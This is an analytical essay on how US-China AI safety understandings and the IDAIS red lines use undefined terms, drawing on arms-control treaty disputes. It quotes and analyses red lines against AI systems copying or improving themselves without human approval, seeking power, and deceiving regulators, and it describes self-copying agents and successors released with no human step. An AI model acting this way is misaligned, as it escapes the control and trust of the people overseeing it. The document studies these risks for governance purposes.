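# Defining "iteration", "help" and "autonomous" in AI safety agreements between governments

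## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI safety, and in which words?

Many proposals for limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come down to prohibiting AI systems from improving themselves, helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or acting autonomously in certain matters, above all war. These prohibitions are easy to accept but hard to apply, because "improve", "help" and "autonomous" each cover a wide range of conduct. Two governments can sign the same sentence with different conduct in mind, and then neither can show the other that it has kept its word. The United States and China are the main case, since their companies build most of the strongest systems.

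A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal rather than only answer questions. A red line is a capability that parties say no AI system may have, or an act that none may perform. Verification is how one party determines whether another is keeping a commitment. Track-two dialogue means talks between experts from two countries who are not government officials, often with their governments' knowledge.

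Diplomatic commitments also come in different forms. A leaders' understanding is what two heads of government told each other, and outsiders learn of it from each side's published summary, called a readout. A joint statement is a single text that both governments approve and publish. It carries political weight but normally creates no legal duty. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. It usually says how it enters into force and how a party may leave, and sometimes includes definitions and inspections. Washington and Beijing have no treaty on AI, and most of what they have agreed reached the public through separate accounts from each government.

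### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The official talks go back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch of technical experts and diplomats. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. In the reading of Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*,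 Beijing treated the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like the earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Accounts of the meeting's subject differ too. Brookings says it was military applications, while Fudan says it was AI risks and global governance.

Agreed wording came six months later, in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed, in Asia Society's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society, writing before the talks resumed in 2026, counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The wording covers a single decision, which it leaves to people, and is probably better for being so narrow. It does not cover what informs that decision, such as early warning or the options that software presents to a president, and it includes no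 method of checking compliance.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Two years after Geneva, President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and would open a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman gave no agenda, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of talks on "AI protocols" that would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

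Chinese scholars were already asking for more exact language. AI Safety in China collected their views, which are not government policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow topics instead, including a dialogue on terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima sentence. He argued that since nobody will ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether, the two sides need red lines for its use there that both can accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan added the condition that China would not be folded into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". If she is right, China is unlikely to accept a definition drafted in Washington, however good it is.

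### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took about four months to begin. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit, and that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents bearing on national security.

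Trump publicly opposed going further. On the morning of the summit talks, 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and claimed that China held the same position. Xi's own words don't fully support that claim. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Xi wanted to continue the dialogue and jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI", and that he demanded that "AI must be kept under human control".

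Each government published its own list of the results. China's appeared as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American list was a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | Chinese text, from Xinhua | US text, from The Korea Times |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
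| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Second measure | a communication channel "for AI incidents" | a communication channel "for SI incidents" |

The two lists are so similar that they look like versions of one draft. The most visible difference is the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump prefers the US name, and Beijing would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". The verbs matter more for limiting AI. The governments will "exchange views" and "establish" a channel, but neither list forbids any system from doing anything. Neither list defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious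 enough for the channel.

Washington and Beijing started with alerts. The day before the talks, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed a more ambitious sequence to the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that he wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and only then set up a global alert system.

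Bessent gave a little more detail on the dialogue on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and he again mentioned the direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. This is the fullest official description of what the talks cover, and it comes only from the US side. It describes sharing methods and sets no limits, though a shared testing method could later support a limit.

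### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Reports have since conflated several statements about what they agreed there, although the statements differ in who made them, what they cover and how strong they are.

Trump spoke to the American network NBC the same day. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, he said that he and Xi thought it a good thing to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. (These remarks are translated back from Greek, and "minimum guardrails", the phrase in the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), may be a paraphrase.) At the White House the next day, he used the future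 tense, saying "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would work them out or how the two countries would apply them.

Only Bessent's account includes the substance of the agreement. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes all three statements. The first covers any military decision, while the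 others cover only major actions or the launch of major operations. Such differences are forgivable in a spoken interview, but there is no official text to show which version is authoritative.

The Chinese record is a single sentence in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions or guardrails. It presents the sentence as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as an agreement, although it explicitly records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

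Bessent is a good witness to the military understanding because he was at the table when the meeting opened, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. The gist of his account also fits both the Lima sentence and Xi's repeated phrase about human control. But VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The leaders were able to put a shared position in writing. On the same day in Shenzhen, China, Russia and the United States issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The cautious reading is that Trump and Xi share a principle, and that the sentence about autonomy is an American minister's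 recollection of it.

Officials have worded the principle differently. The Lima agreement called for "human control" over one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, while Xi wants AI as a whole under "human control". Bessent spoke on 10 November of human judgment "in command" and ten days later of humans being "involved". Involvement is much weaker than control, since an officer who watches a screen while software selects targets is involved but doesn't control the selection.

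It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The Korea Times thought the date probably referred to the Shenzhen meeting itself, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Xinhua's account of the day mentions no separate session of officials, and it has not been established whether one took place elsewhere that month or what came of it. The presidents have another opportunity in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

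### The red lines that scientists wrote

Of the three ideas, only autonomy appears in these official accounts of US-China talks, and only in Bessent's spoken version. An earlier text containing all three came from researchers who had no mandate from either government. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that resembles track-two diplomacy but draws on more than two countries. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the hosts as FAR.AI's Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

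IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the red lines below. Words it leaves undefined are in bold.

| Heading in the statement | What no AI system should do or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous Replication or Improvement | "copy or **improve** itself without **explicit** human **approval** and **assistance**", which includes creating new systems "of **similar or greater abilities**" |
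| Power Seeking | "take actions to **unduly** increase its **power and influence**" |
| Assisting Weapon Development | "**substantially** increase the **ability** of **actors** to **design** weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions that ban biological and chemical arms |
| Cyberattacks | "**autonomously** execute cyberattacks resulting in **serious** financial losses or **equivalent harm**" |
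| Deception | "**consistently** cause its designers or regulators to **misunderstand**" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines |

The statement's provision on self-improvement covers successors as well as copies. It doesn't define "improve", so it is unclear whether a higher test score, a cheaper model or a new skill would count. The "and" between "approval" and "assistance" causes more trouble. If a system needs both, a laboratory that approves a fully automated training run violates the statement, because no human assisted. If either is enough, a director could sign one blanket approval in January and comply all year. "Assistance" could mean designing the experiments or just switching on the machines.

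The weapons line depends on the word "substantially", but the text gives no baseline. An AI system may greatly increase what a student can do but add very little to what a state laboratory can do, and "actors" covers both. The heading refers to "assisting", while the sentence beneath it refers to increasing somebody's ability. A system may assist someone without increasing their ability. The clause about the conventions is also odd, because those treaties bind states and it's hard to see how software could violate one. Perhaps the drafters meant the ability of actors to violate them.

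The first heading uses the word "Autonomous", and the sentence under it comes close to defining it as "without explicit human approval and assistance". The cyberattack line uses "autonomously" with no such explanation. If the word has the same meaning there, the line doesn't cover an attack that a person ordered and helped to carry out, however much damage it does. No heading names military weapons, so the statement is of little use in interpreting what Bessent described.

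The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is *able* to do, so enforcing them requires testing systems before anything goes wrong. The line on power seeking limits what a system does, which requires monitoring systems in use. Even the organisers varied the wording. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published within a week of the meeting, describes the weapons line as covering systems that "enable building" such weapons. This wording refers to building rather than design and omits "substantially".

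Scientists and governance experts signed this statement, but no governments did, and it is not binding. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, lists it as "enacted", which means only that the group adopted it. The participants presented it to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic. The signatories knew their work was unfinished. In IDAIS's text, they called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them, and they wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not.

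## How precise does a word in an agreement need to be?

Under Bessent's last version of the Shenzhen understanding, no major military operation should start without human involvement. If both governments had signed that sentence, they could still have disagreed in good faith about what it covered, because it doesn't define "major". American officers might apply the word to any strike on another country's territory. Chinese officers might apply it only to operations that need approval from the top, which would exclude a swarm of drones defending a ship for ten minutes.

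Problems arise when one side wants to build something that only the more permissive reading allows. It can go ahead without cheating, because its lawyers can adopt that reading, perhaps sincerely. When the other side protests, the first replies that the operation was not a "major" one. The two governments may agree on every fact, including who was on watch and what the software did, and still be unable to settle the accusation because they disagree about what "major" means. Meanwhile, people in both countries have heard that their leaders agreed on guardrails, and they assume that a prohibition is in force. Engineers can't check compliance either, because they can't design a test without knowing which result counts as a failure.

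Most of this has happened before in arms control. The parties to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty later disagreed about what its words meant. The main nuclear powers say they interpret the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) the same way, but they can't tell whether the others are following that interpretation.

### "Develop, test, or deploy"

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Their countries agreed not to defend their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. According to *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988), the reasoning was that neither country would strike first while it remained exposed to retaliation.

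The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, is exact in much of its text. For example, each side may place at most a hundred launchers within 150 kilometres of its capital. The wording on technology is looser. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under Article V, neither side may "develop, test, or deploy" such systems or their components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land.

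The negotiators knew that other technologies would come, and they addressed them in an agreed statement, a text attached to an agreement that records how both parties read it. Agreed Statement D, reproduced in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), concerns systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers in place of interceptor missiles. If such systems "are created in the future", specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and then to agreement through the treaty's amendment procedure.

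In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield that would include weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted research, testing and development of new physical concepts, and ruled out only deployment. People have since called this the broad reading.

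| Words in the text | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "currently consisting of" (Article II) | The list gives the components of 1972 as examples, and the definition covers anything that does the same job | The list limits the definition to the technology of 1972 |
| "develop, test, or deploy" (Article V) | Covers every space-based or mobile system, whatever its physics | Covers only systems of the 1972 type |
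| "created in the future" (Agreed Statement D) | Adds a limit on deploying new technology at fixed sites on land, which Article V leaves open | Is the only provision on new technology, and restricts only its deployment |
| Example: testing a laser weapon in space | Forbidden | Allowed |

The day after the broadcast, Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, wrote to McFarlane in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that the legal question was ambiguous. Both governments accepted that to "create" a system could include researching, developing and testing it. They had not settled whether Statement D therefore permitted all that work in space, or whether Article V still confined it to fixed sites on land. Nitze wrote that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972 and the Soviets had resisted them. Senator Pete Wilson concluded that the American negotiators had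 tried and failed to get the narrow reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*.

The Reagan administration had an interest in the broad reading. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that it "came to light" while officials were searching the treaty and its record for the boundaries of the SDI programme. At a press conference quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Reagan said the narrow interpretation could "set us back in what we were trying to accomplish". A convenient reading can still be correct. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, studied the record and found the broad reading fully justified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. But he conceded that some Nixon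 officials had implied the opposite to the Senate before it approved the treaty, so if he was right, the senators had voted for stricter limits than the Soviets had accepted. Senator Sam Nunn and De Tar both concluded that the narrow reading was correct. They probably have the better case, because Washington and Moscow had both followed the narrow reading for about fifteen years, and what parties do under a treaty is good evidence of what they meant by it.

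The dispute caused the administration trouble abroad and in the Senate, even though it was not using the broader permission it claimed. The Soviets said that the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out, and many European allies objected, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that Secretary of State George Shultz responded by saying Washington would keep to the narrow reading in practice, while insisting that the broad one was justified. Yuri Nazarkin (2021), writing from the Soviet side in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, names missile defence as the main reason the 1985 and 1986 summits produced no agreements. Nunn later threatened to delay the next nuclear treaty until the Senate could review its complete negotiating record,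 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*. He said that after the ABM reinterpretation, senators would be neglecting their duty if they did not review it. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Nitze had also seen that the argument could be used against the United States. Agreed Statement F banned phased-array radars whose power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres exceeded three million, with an exception for radars that track objects in space. Washington was accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Nitze warned that this accusation depended on reading Statement F in the light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence relied on the statement's words alone. A government that read Statement D word by word could hardly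 complain when the other side read Statement F the same way. The case also shows drafters that an exact limit may not prevent a dispute, since the two governments disagreed over the exception, which depended on the radar's purpose.

### "Any other nuclear explosion"

Article I of the test-ban treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The treaty deliberately leaves this phrase undefined. The United States decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems, according to the official American analysis in FAS's *Article I*.

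Weapons laboratories fire chemical explosives around plutonium to study how warheads behave. According to InDepthNews, no critical mass forms in a subcritical experiment, so no chain reaction sustains itself. In a "hydronuclear" test, a chain reaction does sustain itself for an instant and releases a small amount of nuclear energy. Whether that counts as a nuclear explosion depends on how much energy a nuclear explosion must release.

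The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about which tests to ban. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States first wanted them to agree among themselves that tests with a yield of up to four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of explosive could continue. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests and asked for a ban on any test "which releases nuclear energy". It would not accept an American "zero" that still allowed tests of up to four pounds. Other nuclear powers wanted a much higher limit. The Acronym Institute says this left a choice between banning tests of any yield and setting a limit high enough to satisfy everyone with a test programme. An expert report for the US Department of Energy then found that tests below a kiloton (a thousand tonnes of TNT) would do little to keep the American stockpile safe, and France's return to testing caused public outrage. In August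 1995 President Bill Clinton proposed banning tests of any yield.

The CTBT does not contain the words "zero yield". The Arms Control Association derives that standard from the negotiating record and Clinton's proposal. Its director, Daryl Kimball, says in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five powers understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. This standard allows subcritical experiments but prohibits hydronuclear tests. The powers therefore share, at least officially, a fairly precise meaning of "explosion", although the treaty does not define the word.

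This meaning is very hard to check. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the organisation's monitoring network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere on Earth. That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd expects the network to become more sensitive, but he said it would never register values near zero because it wasn't designed to. The present threshold is more than 250,000 times a yield of four pounds. According to an analysis from the time of the negotiations, held by FAS, any permitted experiments would have to be readily distinguishable from forbidden ones, but nobody outside the test site can make that distinction today.

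Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, trace how American accusations widened from earlier assessments that Russia had conducted supercritical experiments. In October 2025 President Trump ordered testing on an "equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that both Russia and China had been testing. He said China had set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling", which means firing the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. According to Space War, he put the yield at about ten tonnes.

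Floyd confirmed that the network had registered two very small events twelve seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for the network to establish their cause. China denied the charge. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it as of mid-February. In October, Kimball still called the seismic data inconclusive. The treaty provides for inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. That still requires ratification by nine states, including the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

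A better definition would not help resolve the accusation against China, which lacks evidence. A ten-tonne explosion at Lop Nor would plainly break the treaty on the zero-yield reading that all five powers now profess, and it would have far exceeded even the four pounds that Washington first wanted to allow. The accusation against Russia depends much more on what the word means, because it concerns experiments at the very edge of a chain reaction. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out that states can call such activities "experiments" rather than "tests", and that arguments about definitions can then turn into arguments about intent.

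As of November 2026 the dispute was unresolved on both counts. Floyd's organisation was rehearsing in Namibia an on-site inspection that it has no authority to carry out for real. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a muffled test looks like. Kommersant reported that Moscow had warned it would test if Washington did. In *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, the Deep Cuts Commission asks the three powers to open their test sites to one another and to begin expert talks on the zero-yield standard, which is roughly the discussion that negotiators avoided in the 1990s.

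### What vagueness is good for

Both treaties also provide evidence against defining every term. If the five powers had insisted on defining "nuclear explosion", they might still be arguing over whether to allow yields of pounds or tonnes. Diplomats call the alternative constructive ambiguity. The parties choose wording that each can accept and defend at home, and leave their disagreement for a time when it may be easier to resolve or may no longer matter. This approach has worked well for the test ban. Although the treaty has not entered into force, it has 188 signatories, and Kimball says that no state openly violates it.

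Washington and Beijing can find it hard to agree on even a short sentence. The Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* by Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser at the time. If the two governments had also tried to define "human control", the statement would quite possibly not exist. In September 2026 they could not agree on a name for their dialogue, but opened it anyway.

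Another weakness of exact lines is that people design up to them. In 1972 the American delegation tried to define "tested in an ABM mode" by listing observable events that would qualify. One was a flight test against a target with the trajectory of a strategic ballistic missile, which a satellite in orbit does not follow. A State Department (1987) paper from early that year lists positions for the government to affirm, including that a test against an object in orbit is not a test in an ABM mode, and that the limits do not cover "subcomponents" too weak to do a component's job. By then SDI had intercepted an object in orbit, in an experiment called Delta 180. Nitze, in *Broad Interpretation*, records that its planners had designed it to comply with the narrow reading. So even the narrow reading allowed a test that taught engineers a good deal about hitting objects in space.

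Technical definitions also go out of date. Agreed Statement D was an honest attempt to prevent this, but it became the basis for the broad reading. Fifteen years later, officials were arguing about devices that fitted none of the old categories. Another State Department (1987) document notes that many planned tests of "kinetic kill vehicles", which destroy a target by ramming it, would be lawful under the broad view only if the vehicles were not "missiles". It adds that the treaty did not define a "component" based on new physics. Supporters of SDI blamed the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that nobody could judge strategic defences without investigating technology that had appeared since 1972, and that the narrow reading was holding scientists back. AI changes faster than missile defence did, so a list of forbidden techniques would presumably go out of date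 sooner.

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes the content of a duty in advance, as the limit of a hundred launchers does. A standard names a purpose or a quality and leaves someone to work out afterwards what it required, as Article I of the ABM Treaty does when it forbids each side to "provide a base for" a nationwide defence. Rules take more work to write than standards but are simpler to apply. They are also easier to get around, because people can stop just short of a known limit, while cautious people keep well away from a limit that is uncertain. Inside a country, a court can decide what a standard such as "reasonable care" meant in a particular case. No court can compel Washington and Beijing, so under a standard each government in practice judges itself. The legal argument for standards is therefore much weaker between states.

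The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list of germs. Its first article forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion. It covers pathogens that nobody has synthesised yet, and a laboratory cannot escape it by altering a gene so that an organism no longer matches a list. It also lets a vaccine maker grow the same bacterium that a weapons programme may not. This approach is attractive for AI because, as Sullivan notes, one model can both advance science and help to produce lethal effects.

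A ban based on purpose is hard to check from outside, because a photograph doesn't show what equipment is for. Two fermenters can look identical even if only one is being used to break the ban. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The wording wasn't at fault, since making germs into weapons breaks the convention on any reading. But the convention didn't provide for inspections, and when a ban depends on purpose, outsiders have very little to look for unless they can go inside and ask questions.

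### Whether to sign anything

The Soviet programme is one of two examples in the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the Washington think tank published in May 2026, the week before Trump went to Beijing. R Street welcomed the talks but warned against formal agreements. Its other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. The signatories planned their fleets around the limits for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked. In both cases, those that kept their word were worse off. R Street expects AI to be harder still, because counting a model's parameters reveals little about its capability and a compliant research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. It would prefer continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels, on the model of the Cold War hotline.

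This is a serious argument, and the point about indistinguishable research programmes is close to what the test ban shows about yields near zero. The naval example fits less well. R Street attributes both failures to difficult verification and easy defection, but Japan left openly. Tonnage was about as easy to count as anything in arms control, so the case shows that a good definition can't keep a party in an agreement it has decided to leave.

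The record of the past forty years doesn't support R Street's further assumption that an unsigned understanding leaves both sides free. Reagan's officials believed that the signed text of the ABM Treaty allowed them to test in space, but they held back because of what earlier officials had told the Senate and what allies expected. The nuclear testing moratoria are voluntary and each power declared its own, yet Washington has complained since 2025 that it observed its moratorium while Russia and China did not. Unwritten restraint weighs most on the government with the more inquisitive legislature, press and allies, which between these two is usually the American one. Shenzhen may already be an example. An American minister has publicly described a limit on autonomy in major military actions, and China has published no such limit, so if that statement later embarrasses either government, it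 will be Washington. R Street could fairly answer that a government can drop an oral understanding overnight. A government can also drop a treaty, but more slowly. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and a statement of reasons.

### When precision pays

Precision is worthwhile only if the parties already want roughly the same restraint. If they don't, drafting a definition will expose their disagreement, which is useful in private talks between experts but could prevent an agreement the week before a summit. In 1995 the nuclear powers could not agree on any yield limit above zero for nuclear tests, and better drafting would not have changed that.

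Something observable must also change at the line the word draws, or inspectors must have the right to inspect on site. A limit of 500 tonnes would have matched what the monitoring network could detect, but it would have allowed explosions that the treaty's supporters wanted to stop. The negotiators chose the limit they believed in over one they could check from a distance, which was defensible as long as on-site inspections were going to follow. Some agreements avoid the problem with a counting rule, which by convention treats something visible as standing for something hidden.

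A good threshold is one where activity just below it is of little use to the parties. Washington could accept a zero-yield limit on nuclear tests because tests below a kiloton had been found to do little for the American stockpile, so it gave up little by forgoing them. If activity just below a threshold is almost as useful as activity just above it, every party has a reason to go right up to the limit. The parties also need an agreed way to change the threshold as the technology changes, whether through a standing commission or a review at fixed dates.

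When only some of these conditions hold, negotiators can combine a standard with examples. The American statement on "tested in an ABM mode" introduced its list of observable events with "for example", so that inspectors would know what to look for but engineers could not take the list to mean that everything else was allowed. But the statement was unilateral and did not bind the Soviet Union, and the two governments did not agree on a joint text defining the phrase until November 1978.

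## When does an AI system count as improving itself?

Negotiators who wanted a standard with examples for self-improvement could find examples easily, but would struggle to agree on which to forbid. In the broadest sense, an AI system improves itself whenever it contributes to changes that make it, or a successor, more capable. That covers an assistant that keeps notes on what worked last week, which hardly anyone wants to ban. It also covers a system that designs, trains and releases its own replacement without seeking anyone's approval, which is closer to what the drafters of red lines have in mind. The looser term "self-iteration" could refer to either case.

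### What "iteration" could cover

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The software around the model controls what input it receives, which tools it can use and what information is saved for later. A developer can also leave both unchanged and build a successor, a new model with its own weights.

| Activity | Example | What changes | Who starts it | Who approves it |
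|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping notes or memory | An agent records which repair worked on a server and looks it up next time | Surrounding software; the weights stay the same | The agent, as it works | Whoever switched the memory on; usually nobody approves each note |
| Training on its own outputs | A model attempts many maths problems and learns from the attempts that succeed | Weights | Engineers | Engineers approve the run, but rarely the individual examples |
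| Writing code that humans use to train a successor | An agent rewrites a slow part of the training software | The successor, through its training software | The engineer who assigns the task | The engineer who accepts the code |
| Running experiments under human direction | An agent tests forty mixtures of training data and recommends one | The successor, through its design | The researcher who sets the question | The researcher who adopts the result |
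| Producing a successor with no human step | A model sets the goal, then designs, trains and releases a stronger model | The whole successor | An AI system | Nobody |
| Copying itself | An agent moves its weights to another computer and starts them there | Only the number of copies | The agent, or a person who told it to | Nobody, or the person who gave the order |

Memory can make an AI system considerably more capable. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with Voyager, an agent that played the computer game Minecraft. Voyager wrote small programs to complete tasks, kept the ones that worked and reused them later. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, although the weights of its underlying model, GPT-4, never changed. A definition of self-improvement that mentions only weights would exclude Voyager, but one broad enough to include it would probably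 also cover any assistant that remembers its user's preferences.

Training a model on its own outputs changes its weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned by attempting problems while an automatic checker rewarded correct answers. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model generated the solutions it learned from, but people chose the problems, built the checker and started the run. Chinese and American officials could reasonably disagree about whether this was ordinary training or self-improvement.

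In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaEvolve, which writes and tests algorithms, had written faster code for one operation in the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The operation ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Human engineers decided to use the code, but AlphaEvolve had still helped in a small way to build its own successors.

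Copying differs from the other cases because a copy is no better than the original. The IDAIS scientists nevertheless put it under the same heading as improvement, perhaps because either could leave people with more AI than they had agreed to. Ten thousand copies that divide up a task may also achieve more than a single copy would.

### Where existing texts draw the line

IDAIS's clause prohibits AI systems from improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance", regardless of the size or speed of the improvement. Even a very fast process would not breach it if there were enough human participation.

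The companies mostly measure effects instead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development (R&D). The framework gives two signs of full automation: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and progress worth a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

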